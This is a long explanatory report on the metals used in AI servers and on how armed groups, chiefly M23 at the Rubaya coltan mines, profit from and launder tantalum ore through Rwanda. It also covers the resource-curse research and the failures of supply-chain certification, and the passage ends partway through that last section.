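# AI hardware and the governance of mineral extraction

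## What AI hardware is made of and how ore becomes a server

AI hardware is the computing equipment used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Its core is the accelerator, a chip such as an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU) that performs very large numbers of calculations in parallel. Manufacturers mount accelerators on circuit boards and build the boards into servers, which operators run together by the thousand in data centres. A server contains several dozen metals. Copper accounts for most of the weight. Servers also contain much smaller amounts of tin, tantalum, gold, cobalt, gallium and the rare earths, a family of chemically similar metals, several of which make strong magnets.

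The governance of mineral extraction means the rules and institutions that decide who may dig and sell ore, who taxes it and how miners work. In some of the regions that supply these metals, the state cannot reliably enforce the law or keep armed groups away from mines and roads. The eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo is the best-known case, and American and European lawmakers had it in mind when they wrote rules for tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold (3TG). Other metals come from fairly ordinary ore but raise a different problem, because most of the refining happens in China, whose government can license or ban exports. How much either problem matters for AI depends on which metals a server needs, in what amounts, and what happens to the ore between the mine and the server.

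### From the mine to the data centre

Tantalum has one of the longest routes from ore to server. Its central African ore is called coltan, and most of the people who mine it in eastern Congo work by hand in small crews, digging with shovels and using running water to separate the heavy dark grains from the soil. This is artisanal mining, which is often informal and outside effective state control. Anyone who buys a bag at the pit can see where it came from. The owner of a mechanised copper mine in Chile also knows exactly where each truckload started.

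A trader, called a *négociant* in Congo, buys the bags and sends them by porter or motorcycle to a road and then a town. Traders buy from many pits, and nobody can tell by eye which hill a bag of dark sand came from. Later buyers therefore have to rely on a record of its origin, such as a numbered tag on the bag or an entry in a logbook. Systems that keep these records are called traceability schemes, and their accuracy depends on what the person attaching the tag chooses to write down.

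The exporter, usually a licensed trading house, cleans and grades the material, blends lots to reach the tantalum content that buyers pay for, and ships the concentrate abroad in drums. After blending, the export papers cover a mixture, but some physical evidence of origin survives. A laboratory can compare the age and trace elements of individual grains with reference samples from known mines, if the right mines have been sampled and someone is willing to wait for the result.

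Smelting and refining remove the physical evidence of where a mineral was mined. Tantalum plants dissolve the concentrate in acid, separate the tantalum from niobium, a metal that behaves almost identically, and reduce it to a powder. Tin smelters heat ore with carbon in a furnace. Gold refiners melt newly mined gold and old jewellery together. The product is an element of a certain purity, and no test can distinguish Congolese tantalum from Brazilian. Auditors concentrate on smelters and refiners partly because there are only some hundreds of them, compared with many thousands of mines. The auditors mostly check purchase records.

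Several metals are recovered as by-products of processing other materials rather than mined on their own. According to the 2026 critical minerals outlook from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises governments on energy, gallium comes mainly from processing aluminium and zinc ores, and germanium from zinc and coal. Refineries do not always recover these metals, so the useful fact about their origin is which refinery did.

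Component makers then buy refined metal, often from several smelters, and turn it into capacitors, solder paste, plating solutions, magnets and circuit boards. A capacitor maker can usually name the smelters it buys from, but it can rarely tell which smelter's powder went into a given capacitor, and it relies on the smelters' reports to identify the mines.

Chip fabrication is the most concentrated stage of the supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips for advanced AI, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all of them in Taiwan (Van de Graaf, 2025, *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, in the International Monetary Fund's magazine). Memory makers such as SK Hynix supply the stacks of memory beside the processor. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then assemble the boards, power supplies, drives and fans into servers.

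A chip designer can find out quite a lot about how much metal its product contains. For its *HGX H100 PCF Summary*, a carbon footprint sheet for a board that carries H100 accelerators, NVIDIA collected data directly from suppliers, including material composition, for components that make up over 92 per cent of the board's weight. It combined this data with general-purpose life-cycle databases to model the materials. A carbon calculation requires the mass of copper in the board, but not the name of the mine it came from.

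At the end of the supply chain, operators such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta buy the servers and add cabling, transformers, cooling equipment and batteries, which also contain metals that were mined and smelted. An operator that asks where its tantalum came from will typically get a list of smelters, compiled from questionnaires that passed through several layers of suppliers.

### What each metal does

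The current a processor draws can jump within a fraction of a microsecond, faster than the power supply can respond. Capacitors close to the chip store charge and release it to keep the voltage steady. Tantalum works well in capacitors because manufacturers can press its powder into a porous pellet and grow an extremely thin insulating oxide over the whole internal surface, which lets a small, reliable part store a lot of charge. Ceramic and aluminium capacitors can fill many of the same positions on a board, but the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2025* (2025) lists tantalum among the minerals whose substitutes are scarce or seriously worse in cost or performance.

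Tin is the main ingredient of solder, the alloy that joins chips to their packages and other components to the circuit board. Gold resists corrosion, so manufacturers plate electrical contacts with it and draw it into the fine wires that connect some chips to their packages.

The chips themselves also contain metals. Tungsten fills the tiny vertical contacts that link transistors to the wiring above them. Cobalt lines or caps the copper wires in some advanced chips, in layers a few nanometres thick, and helps to stop the copper atoms drifting under heavy current. *Anisotropic thermal conductivity of high bandwidth memory* (2023) examines one of the memory stacks used with accelerators. The researchers fired X-rays at the stack and identified elements from the X-rays that came back. Their software estimated that the stack was 80 per cent silicon, 10 per cent copper, 3 per cent tin, 2 per cent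 nickel, 1.5 per cent tungsten and 0.2 per cent gold. They warn against reading these figures as quantities, because the upper layers absorb part of the signal from the lower ones, but the results show which metals are present. They infer that the vertical connections through the silicon are copper with a little tungsten, and that the solder is tin with a trace of gold.

AI hardware uses compounds of gallium and indium for jobs that silicon does badly. Gallium nitride transistors switch quickly and waste little energy, so they suit the equipment that steps electricity down from the grid to the roughly one volt that a processor uses. Lasers made from indium phosphide or gallium arsenide turn electrical signals into light for the links between racks. The light travels through glass fibre, whose core contains added germanium to bend the light inwards and keep it from leaking out. According to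 the IEA, germanium has few good substitutes in high-performance fibre.

Rare earths, chiefly neodymium and praseodymium, go into the permanent magnets that drive cooling fans and position the heads in hard disks. Copper is in nearly everything, including heat sinks, circuit boards, cables and transformers. According to Van de Graaf, one of the largest data centre campuses can contain nearly as much copper as a medium-sized mine produces in a year.

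Cobalt plays a larger role in backup batteries than in the server itself. AI computing loads can swing by more than half of a server's rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA expects data centres to install around 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030. Lithium-ion batteries often use cobalt in one electrode, but lithium iron phosphate cells contain none, and the IEA attributes slower growth in overall cobalt demand to their rapid spread. A data centre boom could therefore require many batteries but little cobalt.

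### Inside one accelerator

Few studies have measured how much of each metal an accelerator contains. The most detailed, *From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025), analysed the Nvidia A100, an accelerator released in 2020 and widely used in AI data centres. The researchers separated a card into its heat sink, circuit board, main chip with memory, and the small modules that regulate current. The laboratory burned off the plastic at 500°C, ground up the residue and dissolved small samples in acid. It used three acid mixtures because no single one dissolves everything, including one for difficult elements such as silicon, tantalum and gallium. It then measured the solutions with ICP-OES, a technique that heats them in a plasma until each element gives off light at its own wavelengths, with the brightness showing how much of the element is present.

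The card weighs about 1.5 kilograms and yielded 32 elements. These are the masses of the five heaviest and of three others that matter for mineral governance:

| Grams per card | Heat sink | Circuit board | Chip and memory | Current regulators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1,300 | 68.7 | 0.08 | 5.99 | 1,374 |
| Iron | 1.58 | 41.7 | 0.002 | 2.20 | 45.5 |
| Tin | 9.20 | 8.50 | 2.17 | 0.40 | 20.3 |
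| Silicon | 0 | 9.37 | 3.70 | 0.33 | 13.4 |
| Nickel | 8.55 | 2.05 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 11.1 |
| Silver | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Gold | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.043 |
| Cobalt | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.017 |

Most of the card's weight is copper, and about 95 per cent of that copper is in the heat sink. A hundred thousand such cards would contain roughly 137 tonnes of copper, 2 tonnes of tin, 4.3 kilograms of gold and 1.7 kilograms of cobalt. By comparison, the world mines about 300,000 tonnes of tin a year.

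In the analysis, the heat sink has more gold than the circuit board, which is odd because gold in electronics is normally used on contacts and in joints. The heat sink is a large piece of copper, and its measured gold content is about 20 parts per million, which may be little more than background.

The results include no tantalum, tungsten, gallium, germanium, indium or rare earths. This does not mean the card contains no tungsten, because the X-ray work on memory stacks found it in the same type of memory that the A100 uses. The result for tantalum is more reliable, since the laboratory chose an acid mixture that would dissolve it, so this card may use little or none. A server could well contain tantalum elsewhere, for instance in solid-state drives, which often have tantalum capacitors to keep them running long enough to save data when the power fails. The A100 figures are therefore useful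 for estimating AI's demand for copper and tin, but almost no use for estimating its demand for coltan.

Falk and colleagues went on to convert training runs into cards. They divided the number of calculations that a model needs by the number that one card can deliver over its working life, after allowing for the share of its peak speed that real training achieves:

cards used up = training calculations ÷ (peak speed × lifetime × utilisation)

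OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so the study used an outside estimate of 1.73 × 10²⁵ calculations for training. Assuming 35 per cent utilisation and a one-year card lifetime, it calculated that training used up about 5,000 cards and 7 tonnes of toxic material. Copper makes up about 6.9 of the 7 tonnes, and the study classes it as toxic because of the hazards of mining and processing it. The card count represents whole card lifetimes, not the number of cards OpenAI used. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on some 25,000 A100s for around three months, which used up only part of each card's life.

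Other research also finds that the metal burden lies mostly outside the silicon. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, estimated metal depletion, which weights the mass of each metal by its scarcity relative to antimony. Their model adds up the processor, the memory and a fixed amount for the casing, heat sink, circuit board and transport of components. With the A100's dimensions in the formula, the processor and memory account for roughly 0.1 per cent of the total. They also found that depletion per card stayed mostly flat across 174 Nvidia models released between 2013 and 2024. This result is less reliable, because the model gives every card the same fixed amount, taken from the A100, which largely explains the flat trend.

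An accelerator is only one part of a server. Falk and colleagues left out networking, storage, racks, cooling and power supplies, as well as the metal lost in refining and manufacturing, and they present their totals as a lower bound. The power supply looks like a serious omission. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a study of the computing behind the Moshi speech model, lists power supplies, GPUs and memory as the main sources of resource depletion in the hardware.

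### How much data centres will need

Only modelled estimates exist for the whole data centre. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) calculated that data centres' demand for gallium in 2030 could equal up to 10 per cent of today's supply. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, an investor newsletter, reproduces a fuller set of the agency's figures: 2 per cent for copper (512,000 tonnes), 2 per cent for silicon (75,000 tonnes), 3 per cent for rare earths and 11 per cent for gallium.

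These percentages divide what data centres will need in 2030 by what the whole world used in 2024. Total demand for most of these metals is growing, so the true share in 2030 should be lower. The percentages also cover all data centres, and AI accounts for only part of that demand. The underlying data are also limited. Van de Graaf notes how little the industry reports about its use of minerals, and Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, cite corporate secrecy as one reason they could not give precise figures for environmental harm.

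The IEA's 2026 work gives no strong reason to change the mineral estimates. It now expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. This is close to its earlier projection, so the amount of construction assumed in the estimates has hardly changed. Data centre design, however, has changed. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects another fourfold rise by 2027, with a shift to high-voltage direct current inside the data centre. Denser racks need better power electronics, which would tend to increase gallium use. The IEA also projects that mines will fall about 25 per cent short of copper demand in 2035, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Data centres will be minor buyers in that market.

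### How trouble at the mine reaches the server

Bad governance at a mine can reach AI hardware in three ways, and they do not depend on the same facts.

Money is one link between AI hardware and harm at mines. When a server maker buys a part, some of the price passes down through the component maker, smelter, exporter and trader to the pit, where an armed group may tax it or an abusive owner may pocket it. The harm falls on people near the mine and doesn't affect how well the server works. Its size depends on how much money arrives and what the recipients do with it. Since AI hardware uses little of most metals, its direct contribution is probably small, though that doesn't lessen the harm to people at a particular pit. The contribution also depends heavily on whether someone else would have bought the ore anyway.

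False assurance begins when somebody puts a valid tag on a smuggled bag, a smelter records it as clean, and every later company in the supply chain repeats the record in good faith. The tonnage hardly matters, because a few falsely tagged bags make the smelter's declaration untrue, and that declaration covers all the metal it sells. The data centre operator then thinks it has carried out its due diligence, the duty to find and reduce links between its suppliers and abuse, and has no reason to look further.

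Supply can also stop when a pit collapses, fighting closes a road, or a government sets an export quota or refuses licences. The harm then falls on the buyer, and even a tiny shortage can matter, since a factory that lacks a few grams of an essential metal cannot finish the product. The harm depends on how many other suppliers exist, whether engineers can substitute something else, and how much stock buyers hold. Shortages of by-product metals are hard to fix because, for example, a higher gallium price does little to make an aluminium producer process more ore. The smelters that recover such metals are also under strain. The IEA reports that the benchmark fee for smelting copper fell to zero in 2026, which leaves the plants more dependent on by-product sales.

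Measures against one of these problems can worsen another. If buyers leave a region to avoid funding armed groups, they also lose its ore. If a government halts exports, the price abroad rises, which makes it more profitable to smuggle ore across the border and get it tagged.

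## How mines fund armed groups and weaken states

Part of what a buyer pays for a tantalum capacitor can reach whoever controls the mine through the supply chain. Economists have argued for decades about the local effects of this money, mostly under the heading of the resource curse, the finding that mineral wealth can slow growth, weaken institutions or increase conflict. The scope of that finding is disputed. The term covers several mechanisms, and a place can suffer from one of them without the others.

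Mineral exports can hurt the rest of an economy without any wrongdoing, by raising the value of the currency. When a country sells a lot of ore, exporters exchange their dollars for local money and the local currency rises. Farms and factories that also sell abroad then get less local money for each dollar they earn, while their wage bills stay the same, and some close. Economists call this Dutch disease, after the trouble that natural gas exports caused Dutch manufacturers. If the ore price later falls, the country earns less from ore and has already lost some of its other exporters. Because Dutch disease works through the national exchange rate, it explains little about mining areas where traders pay in dollars and smugglers take the ore over the border.

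A rent, in economics, is the difference between what ore sells for and what it costs to dig. Where rents are large, ambitious people can earn more by seeking a permit, a customs post or a share of the revenue than by running a business. When they turn to this rent-seeking, the country loses what they would otherwise have produced.

A government that relies on mineral revenue also has less need to tax its citizens. To collect an income tax, officials must know who lives where and what they earn, and must give people some reason to comply. A government with a few large mines to tax can skip most of this work. Political scientists call such a government a rentier state, and because it neglects administration, it can be weak when a revolt comes.

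Minerals may be a prize worth fighting for, or they may pay for a war that has other causes. In *This mine is mine!*, a study of mining and violence across Africa, Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017) distinguish the two by where the fighting happens. A prize draws fighters to the mine, whereas a source of income lets them fight elsewhere. The researchers also note that a mining boom can reduce conflict if it raises local pay, because fewer people will then give up work to join a rebellion.

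### The argument over institutions

Some mineral-rich countries have done badly, while others, such as Botswana, have done well. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, attribute the difference to the quality of institutions. In their model, capable people can earn a living either by producing something or by grabbing a share of what others produce. Where courts can be bribed and officials hand out permits as favours, a mineral discovery makes grabbing more attractive, talent leaves production, and total income can fall despite the discovery. The economists call such institutions "grabber friendly". Where the law makes grabbing difficult, which they call "producer friendly" institutions, the same discovery adds to income.

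Mehlum and colleagues tested the idea by building on the work of Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner, the economists whose comparisons of growth rates had made the curse famous. Sachs and Warner had concluded that institutions play no role, but Mehlum and colleagues found that they were decisive. A companion paper, *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), adds that minerals may themselves damage institutions. In that case, minerals would harm a badly governed country both by slowing its growth and by weakening its institutions further.

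Brunnschweiler and Bulte (2008), in *The resource curse revisited and revised*, object that much of this literature measures the wrong thing. The usual measure of mineral wealth is resource exports as a share of national income. If two countries each export $1 billion of ore, that share is 20 per cent for a country with a national income of $5 billion and 1 per cent for a country with $100 billion. The ratio measures dependence on minerals, and a country can become dependent because the rest of its economy has failed. The Broker's *The resource curse hype* argues that bad institutions lead to little investment, then to slow growth and a lasting reliance on commodity exports.

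When Brunnschweiler and Bulte treated resource dependence and resource abundance as separate variables, they found that dependence had no effect on growth and abundance raised it. They called the resource curse a red herring in their working paper, but softened this to "may be" a red herring in the published version.

The softer wording was wise, because van der Ploeg and Poelhekke (2010) challenged the abundance figures in their reply, *The Pungent Smell of "Red Herrings"*. They argued that these figures, which are World Bank estimates of the value of underground resources, are proportional to current mineral income. A country that governs its mines badly will earn less from them and so appear to have less in the ground, which brings back the problem the new measure was meant to solve. They also found an error in the data and weaknesses in the statistical method. This undermines the finding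 that minerals help growth, but doesn't by itself show that minerals hurt it.

In eastern Congo, the order of events supports Brunnschweiler and Bulte, at least on how the trouble began. The central government had been losing control of the east since the early 1990s, before coltan was worth much there. Congo's share of world coltan output rose from about zero in 1997 to 12 per cent by 2000, according to *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018). This sequence doesn't show what effect coltan had afterwards.

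### Mineral prices and violence across Africa

Comparisons between countries struggle with this, because countries that have minerals differ from those that lack them in dozens of other ways. Berman and colleagues compared each place with itself. They divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres wide, a little over 10,000 of them, and recorded for every year from 1997 to 2010 whether a square had an active mine and whether it saw any political violence, from riots to battles. Then they checked whether violence in mining squares rose when the world price of the local mineral rose. A fight at one African mine seldom moves a world price, so price changes work as an outside push on the value of the mine. In simplified form, they estimated:

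violence in a square in a given year = α × log of the world price of the mineral mined there + a fixed term for the square + a fixed term for the country in that year

The price is set to zero for squares with no mine. The fixed term for each square absorbs whatever stays the same about it, such as remoteness or an old land dispute. The term for the country and year absorbs national events, such as an election or a government collapse. α is then the extra violence that goes with a higher price.

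The economists estimate α at 0.072 in squares whose mines stayed open throughout. A one-standard-deviation rise in price is 0.78 on the log scale, or slightly more than a doubling. Multiplying the two gives 0.056, so such a rise increases the yearly chance of violence in a mining square from 16.9 to 22.5 per cent. As a check, they randomly assigned minerals to the mining squares 1,000 times, and the effect disappeared.

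Mineral prices almost tripled over the period. Berman and colleagues estimate that the increase accounts for between 14 and 24 per cent of the violence in the average African country with mines, depending on the statistical method. This widely repeated figure gives Mauritania, with a handful of recorded events, the same weight as Congo. The estimated share of all the violence on the continent is lower, between 3.5 and 7.7 per cent, because prices explain rather little in Angola and Congo, where much of the violence happened. The smaller numbers are the better guide to how much of Africa's violence came from the price boom. They may be too low for Congo, since the mine data cover mostly large industrial sites and many Congolese miners dig by hand at sites that the data leave out.

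Higher mineral prices had their largest effects on riots and protests and on attacks on civilians. The estimated effect on battles was well under half as large, and it was not statistically significant in one of the main versions of the analysis. But battles matter more for later conflict. Using records of who won each clash, Berman and colleagues found that after a rebel group captured a mining area, its fighting roughly tripled and spread to other parts of the country. Mines would not have this effect if they were only a prize to fight over, and they read it as evidence that mines give rebels the money to fight.

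Their results only partly support Mehlum and colleagues. Countries with better control of corruption saw less violence when prices rose, but measures of democracy, the rule of law and government effectiveness made little difference. The main analysis excludes tantalum because the only available price series was for American imports, though adding it left the results largely unchanged. More direct evidence on coltan comes from Congo.

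### Why armed groups tax coltan at the mine and gold in the village

Sánchez de la Sierra used two price booms to study how armed groups in eastern Congo decide what to tax. In early 2000 Sony announced the PlayStation 2, and tantalum processors, expecting a shortage, bid the price of coltan up from $90 to $590 a kilogram. The price collapsed at the end of the year. Gold boomed later in the decade, when investors bought it as a safe haven.

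No government had records of what the groups did, so ten surveyors reconstructed the history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites in North and South Kivu for each year from 1995. In each village the surveyors spent a week training local people who knew the area's past to write down its history, and interviewed six to eight households in private. They then held a day-long meeting to settle contradictions between the accounts. Memories of dates and events from more than a decade earlier will contain mistakes. Sánchez de la Sierra considered the remembered local prices so unreliable that he used American prices instead.

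In 2000, the share of coltan areas attacked by armed groups rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 for gold areas. After this violence, many of the groups settled down. A group that plans to stay earns more by keeping rivals out and taking a regular cut than by robbing everyone once. The economist Mancur Olson called such a group a stationary bandit. At coltan mines, the groups blocked the road out, inspected the bags, charged by the amount and gave the diggers some protection. This happened mainly at mines near airstrips, where traders could fly the ore out.

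Armed groups can tax coltan as it leaves the mine because it is heavy. A miner produces about 20 kilograms a day, and a porter carries up to 75 kilograms down a path that a few armed men can watch. A gold miner produces between 1 and 10 grams a day, which can be hidden in a pocket or swallowed, so a customs post at a gold mine collects very little.

When the gold price rose, armed groups sold miners entry permits, which Congolese call visas, and moved to the villages where the miners' families spent the earnings. There they taxed each adult and charged fees for selling at the food market. Taxes like these need tax collectors, a list of residents and a way to settle disputes. One group, the Nduma Defence of Congo-Renovated, controlled 108 villages in 2017 and taxed 38,480 adults. It held a census and tax audits in each village, enlisted the village chiefs to help, and charged businesses a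 10 per cent turnover tax, a rate it chose to compete with the Congolese state's.

Sánchez de la Sierra combined these activities into an index. Doubling the American coltan price raised the index at coltan mines by 0.16 standard deviations, and doubling the gold price raised it in gold villages by 0.33. Both effects are moderate. More surprisingly, when coltan prices rose, groups dismantled the tax offices and courts they already ran in villages near coltan mines. Like a rentier state, they had an easier source of income, in this case roadblocks, and stopped collecting taxes that took more work.

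How residents fared depended on which armed force controlled their village. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by cattle purchases, weddings and the number of people who moved in. Control by a militia raised this measure by 0.24 standard deviations, and control by Congolese army units raised it by 0.32. External groups, which he defined as those that represent foreign ethnic interests and have weak ties to the villages, brought no gain. They carried out 60 per cent of attacks on the villages, and residents regarded them as legitimate in only 17 per cent of cases. These groups include the March 23 Movement (M23), a rebel group that Rwanda backs, but the estimate is an average across several groups and does not isolate the effect of M23.

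A policy that takes away an armed group's regular income but leaves its weapons can make life near a mine more dangerous. In a later paper, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues found that when a Congolese military operation stopped rebels from levying taxes, it inadvertently encouraged them to plunder the people they had been taxing.

### Rubaya

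The hills around Rubaya, a town in the Masisi territory of North Kivu, supply about 15 per cent of the world's tantalum. Congo mined 42 per cent in 2024, according to MINING.COM's *Conflict in Congo threatens supply of key mineral for smartphones and AI*, so Rubaya accounts for roughly a third of the national total. Various Congolese armed groups entered the mines during 2023. M23 took the main roads around the town late that year and held the mines by April 2024.

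*Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (Global Witness, 2026), a year-long investigation by a campaign group, describes a tax system much like the one Sánchez de la Sierra found at coltan mines. Traders pay $4 a kilogram to M23 and $3 to the Rwandan government, sometimes with money advanced by buyers, and carry receipts to show at roadblocks and the border. Erasto Bahati, who ran M23's minerals business, became its governor of North Kivu in March 2025 and chooses which traders may take ore to Rwanda. Much of the ore is given Rwandan tags there. A United Nations group of experts estimated that smugglers moved more than 120 tonnes a month from Rubaya to Rwanda between May and October 2024, and that M23 earned $800,000 a month from taxing production and trade.

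The two levies allow a check on that sum:

120 tonnes × 1,000 kilograms × $4 = $480,000 a month to M23

120 tonnes × 1,000 kilograms × $3 = $360,000 a month to the Rwandan government

M23's levy of $4 a kilogram on 120 tonnes a month would raise $480,000, only 60 per cent of the UN's estimate of $800,000. Both levies together, at $7 a kilogram, would raise $840,000. That is within 5 per cent of the estimate, so the UN experts may have counted the whole $7 as M23's income. The gap could also arise because the UN estimate includes taxes on production, while the $4 may leave out what diggers pay at the pit. The 120 tonnes is a minimum, though M23 would need 200 tonnes a month to reach $800,000 at $4 a kilogram. The rates may also have changed, since the tonnage dates from 2024 and Global Witness published the levies in 2026. The evidence supports only a rough range of $500,000 to $800,000 a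 month, or $6 million to $10 million a year.

ITSCI, an industry scheme that tags bags of ore with their origin, disputes the tonnage. It told Global Witness that the amount of tantalum ore it tagged grew by only 300 tonnes between 2023 and 2024, whereas 120 tonnes a month from May to December would total 960. Global Witness replied that smuggling was already heavy before M23 arrived. M23 can tax every bag that passes its roadblocks, including bags that would have crossed the border anyway. If it had taxed only the additional 300 tonnes, it would have earned about $150,000 a month over those eight months, but nobody has suggested that it exempted the older trade.

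Chinese import data fit the higher estimate better. China's imports of tantalum ore from Rwanda rose from 1,571 tonnes in 2023 to 2,865 in 2025, according to Argus Media (2026), which reports commodity prices and trade. That increase of 1,294 tonnes is close to the 1,440 tonnes that 120 tonnes a month would total in a year. But the match is only suggestive, because American imports from Congo and Rwanda fell to zero over the same period, and some of the increase may be ore that American smelters used to buy.

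A miner told Global Witness that pit workers who defy M23's orders face beatings and fines, and Global Witness has evidence of children working in the pits. In a September 2026 statement on allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), Amnesty International accused M23 fighters of abusing artisanal miners and trafficking gold and coltan to Rwanda, and argued that the plunder may amount to the war crime of pillage.

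The mines are also dangerous. Global Witness reported on allAfrica that a landslide at one of the coltan mines killed more than 200 people in late January 2026, and that rescuers were still digging days later. By June it had counted at least four deadly landslides since M23's takeover. Hand-dug hillside pits also collapsed before M23 took over, and there is no evidence that it caused these landslides. But M23 collects money by the kilogram and bears few of the losses from a collapse, so it has little financial reason to close an unsafe pit.

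### Did the war begin over minerals?

The timing of the current fighting suggests that it did not begin as a war for coltan. It intensified around 2022, but M23 did not hold Rubaya until April 2024. Global Witness, which has good reason to stress the role of minerals, writes that the group at first showed little interest in them as a source of finance or a strategic aim. Sánchez de la Sierra likewise describes the armed groups of the late 1990s as political in origin, with economic motives quickly taking over once the war began.

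Behalal (2026) writes in *Violence for Sale*, a report for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, that M23's advances appear to follow economic considerations, including access to valuable minerals and secure trade routes. He describes coltan as Rwanda's de facto reward. The Congolese government has handed much of its own security to local militias, the Ugandan army and private military companies, and many of these have also found ways to profit from the territory they protect. Behalal concludes that all of them now have an incentive to keep the conflict going.

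The two accounts can be reconciled, because a war can start for one reason and continue for another. There is strong evidence that coltan has helped sustain the war. Global Witness calls it a major source of M23's funding, perhaps the main one. But the revenue is small relative to the scale of the war. Between 7,000 and 12,000 Rwandan troops support M23, and $800,000 a month split among even 7,000 of them would come to about $114 each. It would not buy the drones, anti-aircraft systems and precision missiles that Behalal describes, which depend on Rwanda. If M23 lost its revenue from Rubaya, it would be poorer but would still have Rwanda, its most important backer.

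### Does demand from AI raise M23's income?

Global Witness has linked the war to the AI boom twice in recent months. In a September 2026 article on allAfrica (2026), it argued that AI servers need dense and reliable power, which tantalum capacitors help to provide. If data centres came to compete with defence and electric vehicles for the same limited supply, higher prices could make control of the mines more lucrative and encourage more armed takeovers. Global Witness said harm could grow if AI greatly increases demand while controls remain weak. In late October it published another report linking the rapid growth of AI and electronics to coltan smuggling, according to *How Does the AI Race Feed Congo's Conflicts?* (Sky News Arabia, 2026).

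The PlayStation is a good precedent for this argument. Expected demand from that one product, along with speculation, raised the coltan price more than sixfold, and armed groups responded by taking over mines. The high price drove the takeovers, as consoles never needed enough coltan to explain them. An AI boom could have the same effect if capacitor makers became alarmed and began to hoard.

A smaller increase should have little effect on M23, partly because its levy is a fixed number of dollars per kilogram. M23 gains from a higher world price only if it raises the rate or more ore comes through. If AI added a tenth to world demand for tantalum and Rubaya's output grew in step, M23 would collect another $80,000 a month, based on the UN's estimate. Rwanda's 5 per cent tax on mineral exports, by contrast, rises automatically with the price, and coltan has been the country's second-largest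 export earner since 2023.

A higher price could also lead to more fighting over the mines. If Berman and colleagues' estimate applied to coltan, a 10 per cent rise in price would add about 0.7 percentage points to the yearly chance of violence in a mining area. The estimate comes from industrial mines, so the true figure for hand-dug pits could well be higher.

It is unclear whether AI has been driving the tantalum market. Global Witness bases its September claim on industry reporting that names AI servers as a lasting source of demand for capacitors. The article it links to, in the trade magazine *New Electronics*, has a headline that mentions both AI demand and supply disruptions as the background to a surge in tantalum prices. Either would raise prices, so we can't distinguish between them from a price rise alone. Output data are slightly more useful, because extra demand should increase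 mining while a disruption should reduce it.

The mineral trade has been disrupted repeatedly. M23 took the provincial capitals Goma and Bukavu in January and February 2025, and looted hundreds of tonnes of minerals from warehouses in South Kivu. The Rubaya landslide followed a year later. Argus Media reports that smelters facing pressure from their customers and confusion over which ore is clean have been leaving central Africa to look for supply elsewhere. Smelters can run short of acceptable ore even if miners dig as much as before.

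There is less evidence on the demand side. Rwanda's coltan exports grew more than two and a half times between 2021 and 2025, but much of the ore came from Congo. Exporting Congolese ore through Rwanda raises Rwanda's exports without adding to the world's supply, so the growth may not reflect rising demand. The laboratory that took apart Nvidia's A100 found no tantalum in it. Other parts of a server probably contain some, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how much tantalum data centres consume.

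The timing of the rise in M23's income suggests that AI demand did not cause it. The group's income went from little or nothing to as much as $800,000 a month in the spring of 2024 because it captured the Rubaya mine, which was already supplying the market. Every buyer of tantalum, including AI companies, has contributed to that income since, in proportion to how much they use. If data centres used a tenth of the world's tantalum and drew on Rubaya in the same proportion as other buyers, they would contribute less than $1 million a year to a group that executes and tortures civilians.

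Further growth in demand will not necessarily reach Rubaya either. Australian lithium mines produce tantalum as a by-product, and one producer, Liontown Resources, raised its output to 591 tonnes of tantalum ore in the first half of its 2026 financial year. Smelters avoiding Congolese tantalum can buy from these mines, but the amount available depends on how much lithium the mines produce.

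## How smuggled ore passes certification

Ore from Rubaya cannot legitimately carry an industry tag because the tagging scheme ITSCI stopped issuing tags there in December 2023. ITSCI has also suspended its work in every area that M23 controls. But Rwandan law requires exporters to trace their minerals, and smelters want a record of origin, so the smuggled ore needs a false record.

Most public knowledge of how this happens comes from an investigation Global Witness published in June 2026. Its researchers interviewed more than 70 people, including smugglers, and compared their accounts with trade data for January 2023 to September 2025. After removing shipments recorded twice, once at Rwanda's border and again at the port, they found that seven companies had shipped almost 85 per cent of Rwanda's coltan. Global Witness alleges that at least five of them bought ore from Rubaya. It traced most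 of the exports to eight smelters, all of which had passed the industry's main audit.

### Getting a Rwandan tag

Levies on a 50-kilogram bag of ore bought in Rubaya come to $200 for M23 and $150 for the Rwandan government, and the receipt may be the last accurate record of where the ore came from. Boss Mining Solution, one of the seven exporters, shipped at least 150 tonnes worth $6.6 million in 2024, according to Miningmx's *UN names Rwandan firm in Congo mineral trafficking*. At that price, about $44 a kilogram, the bag is worth some $2,200, so the two levies take about a sixth of its value and leave plenty of margin.

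Rwandan border officials could stop smuggled ore. Smugglers used to avoid them by crossing at lightly watched places, but since M23 took Goma in January 2025, much of the ore has gone through the city's border post. Global Witness observed officials recording coltan that came from Congo, and found no evidence that they had confiscated any in the previous two years. According to *Major Rwandan coltan exporter bought smuggled Congolese minerals, UN report says*, UN experts reported that 195 tonnes of smuggled minerals crossed in the last week of March 2025, often in trucks at night. That week may have been unusual, because M23 had looted warehouses in South Kivu shortly before. The total may also include tin and tungsten ore.

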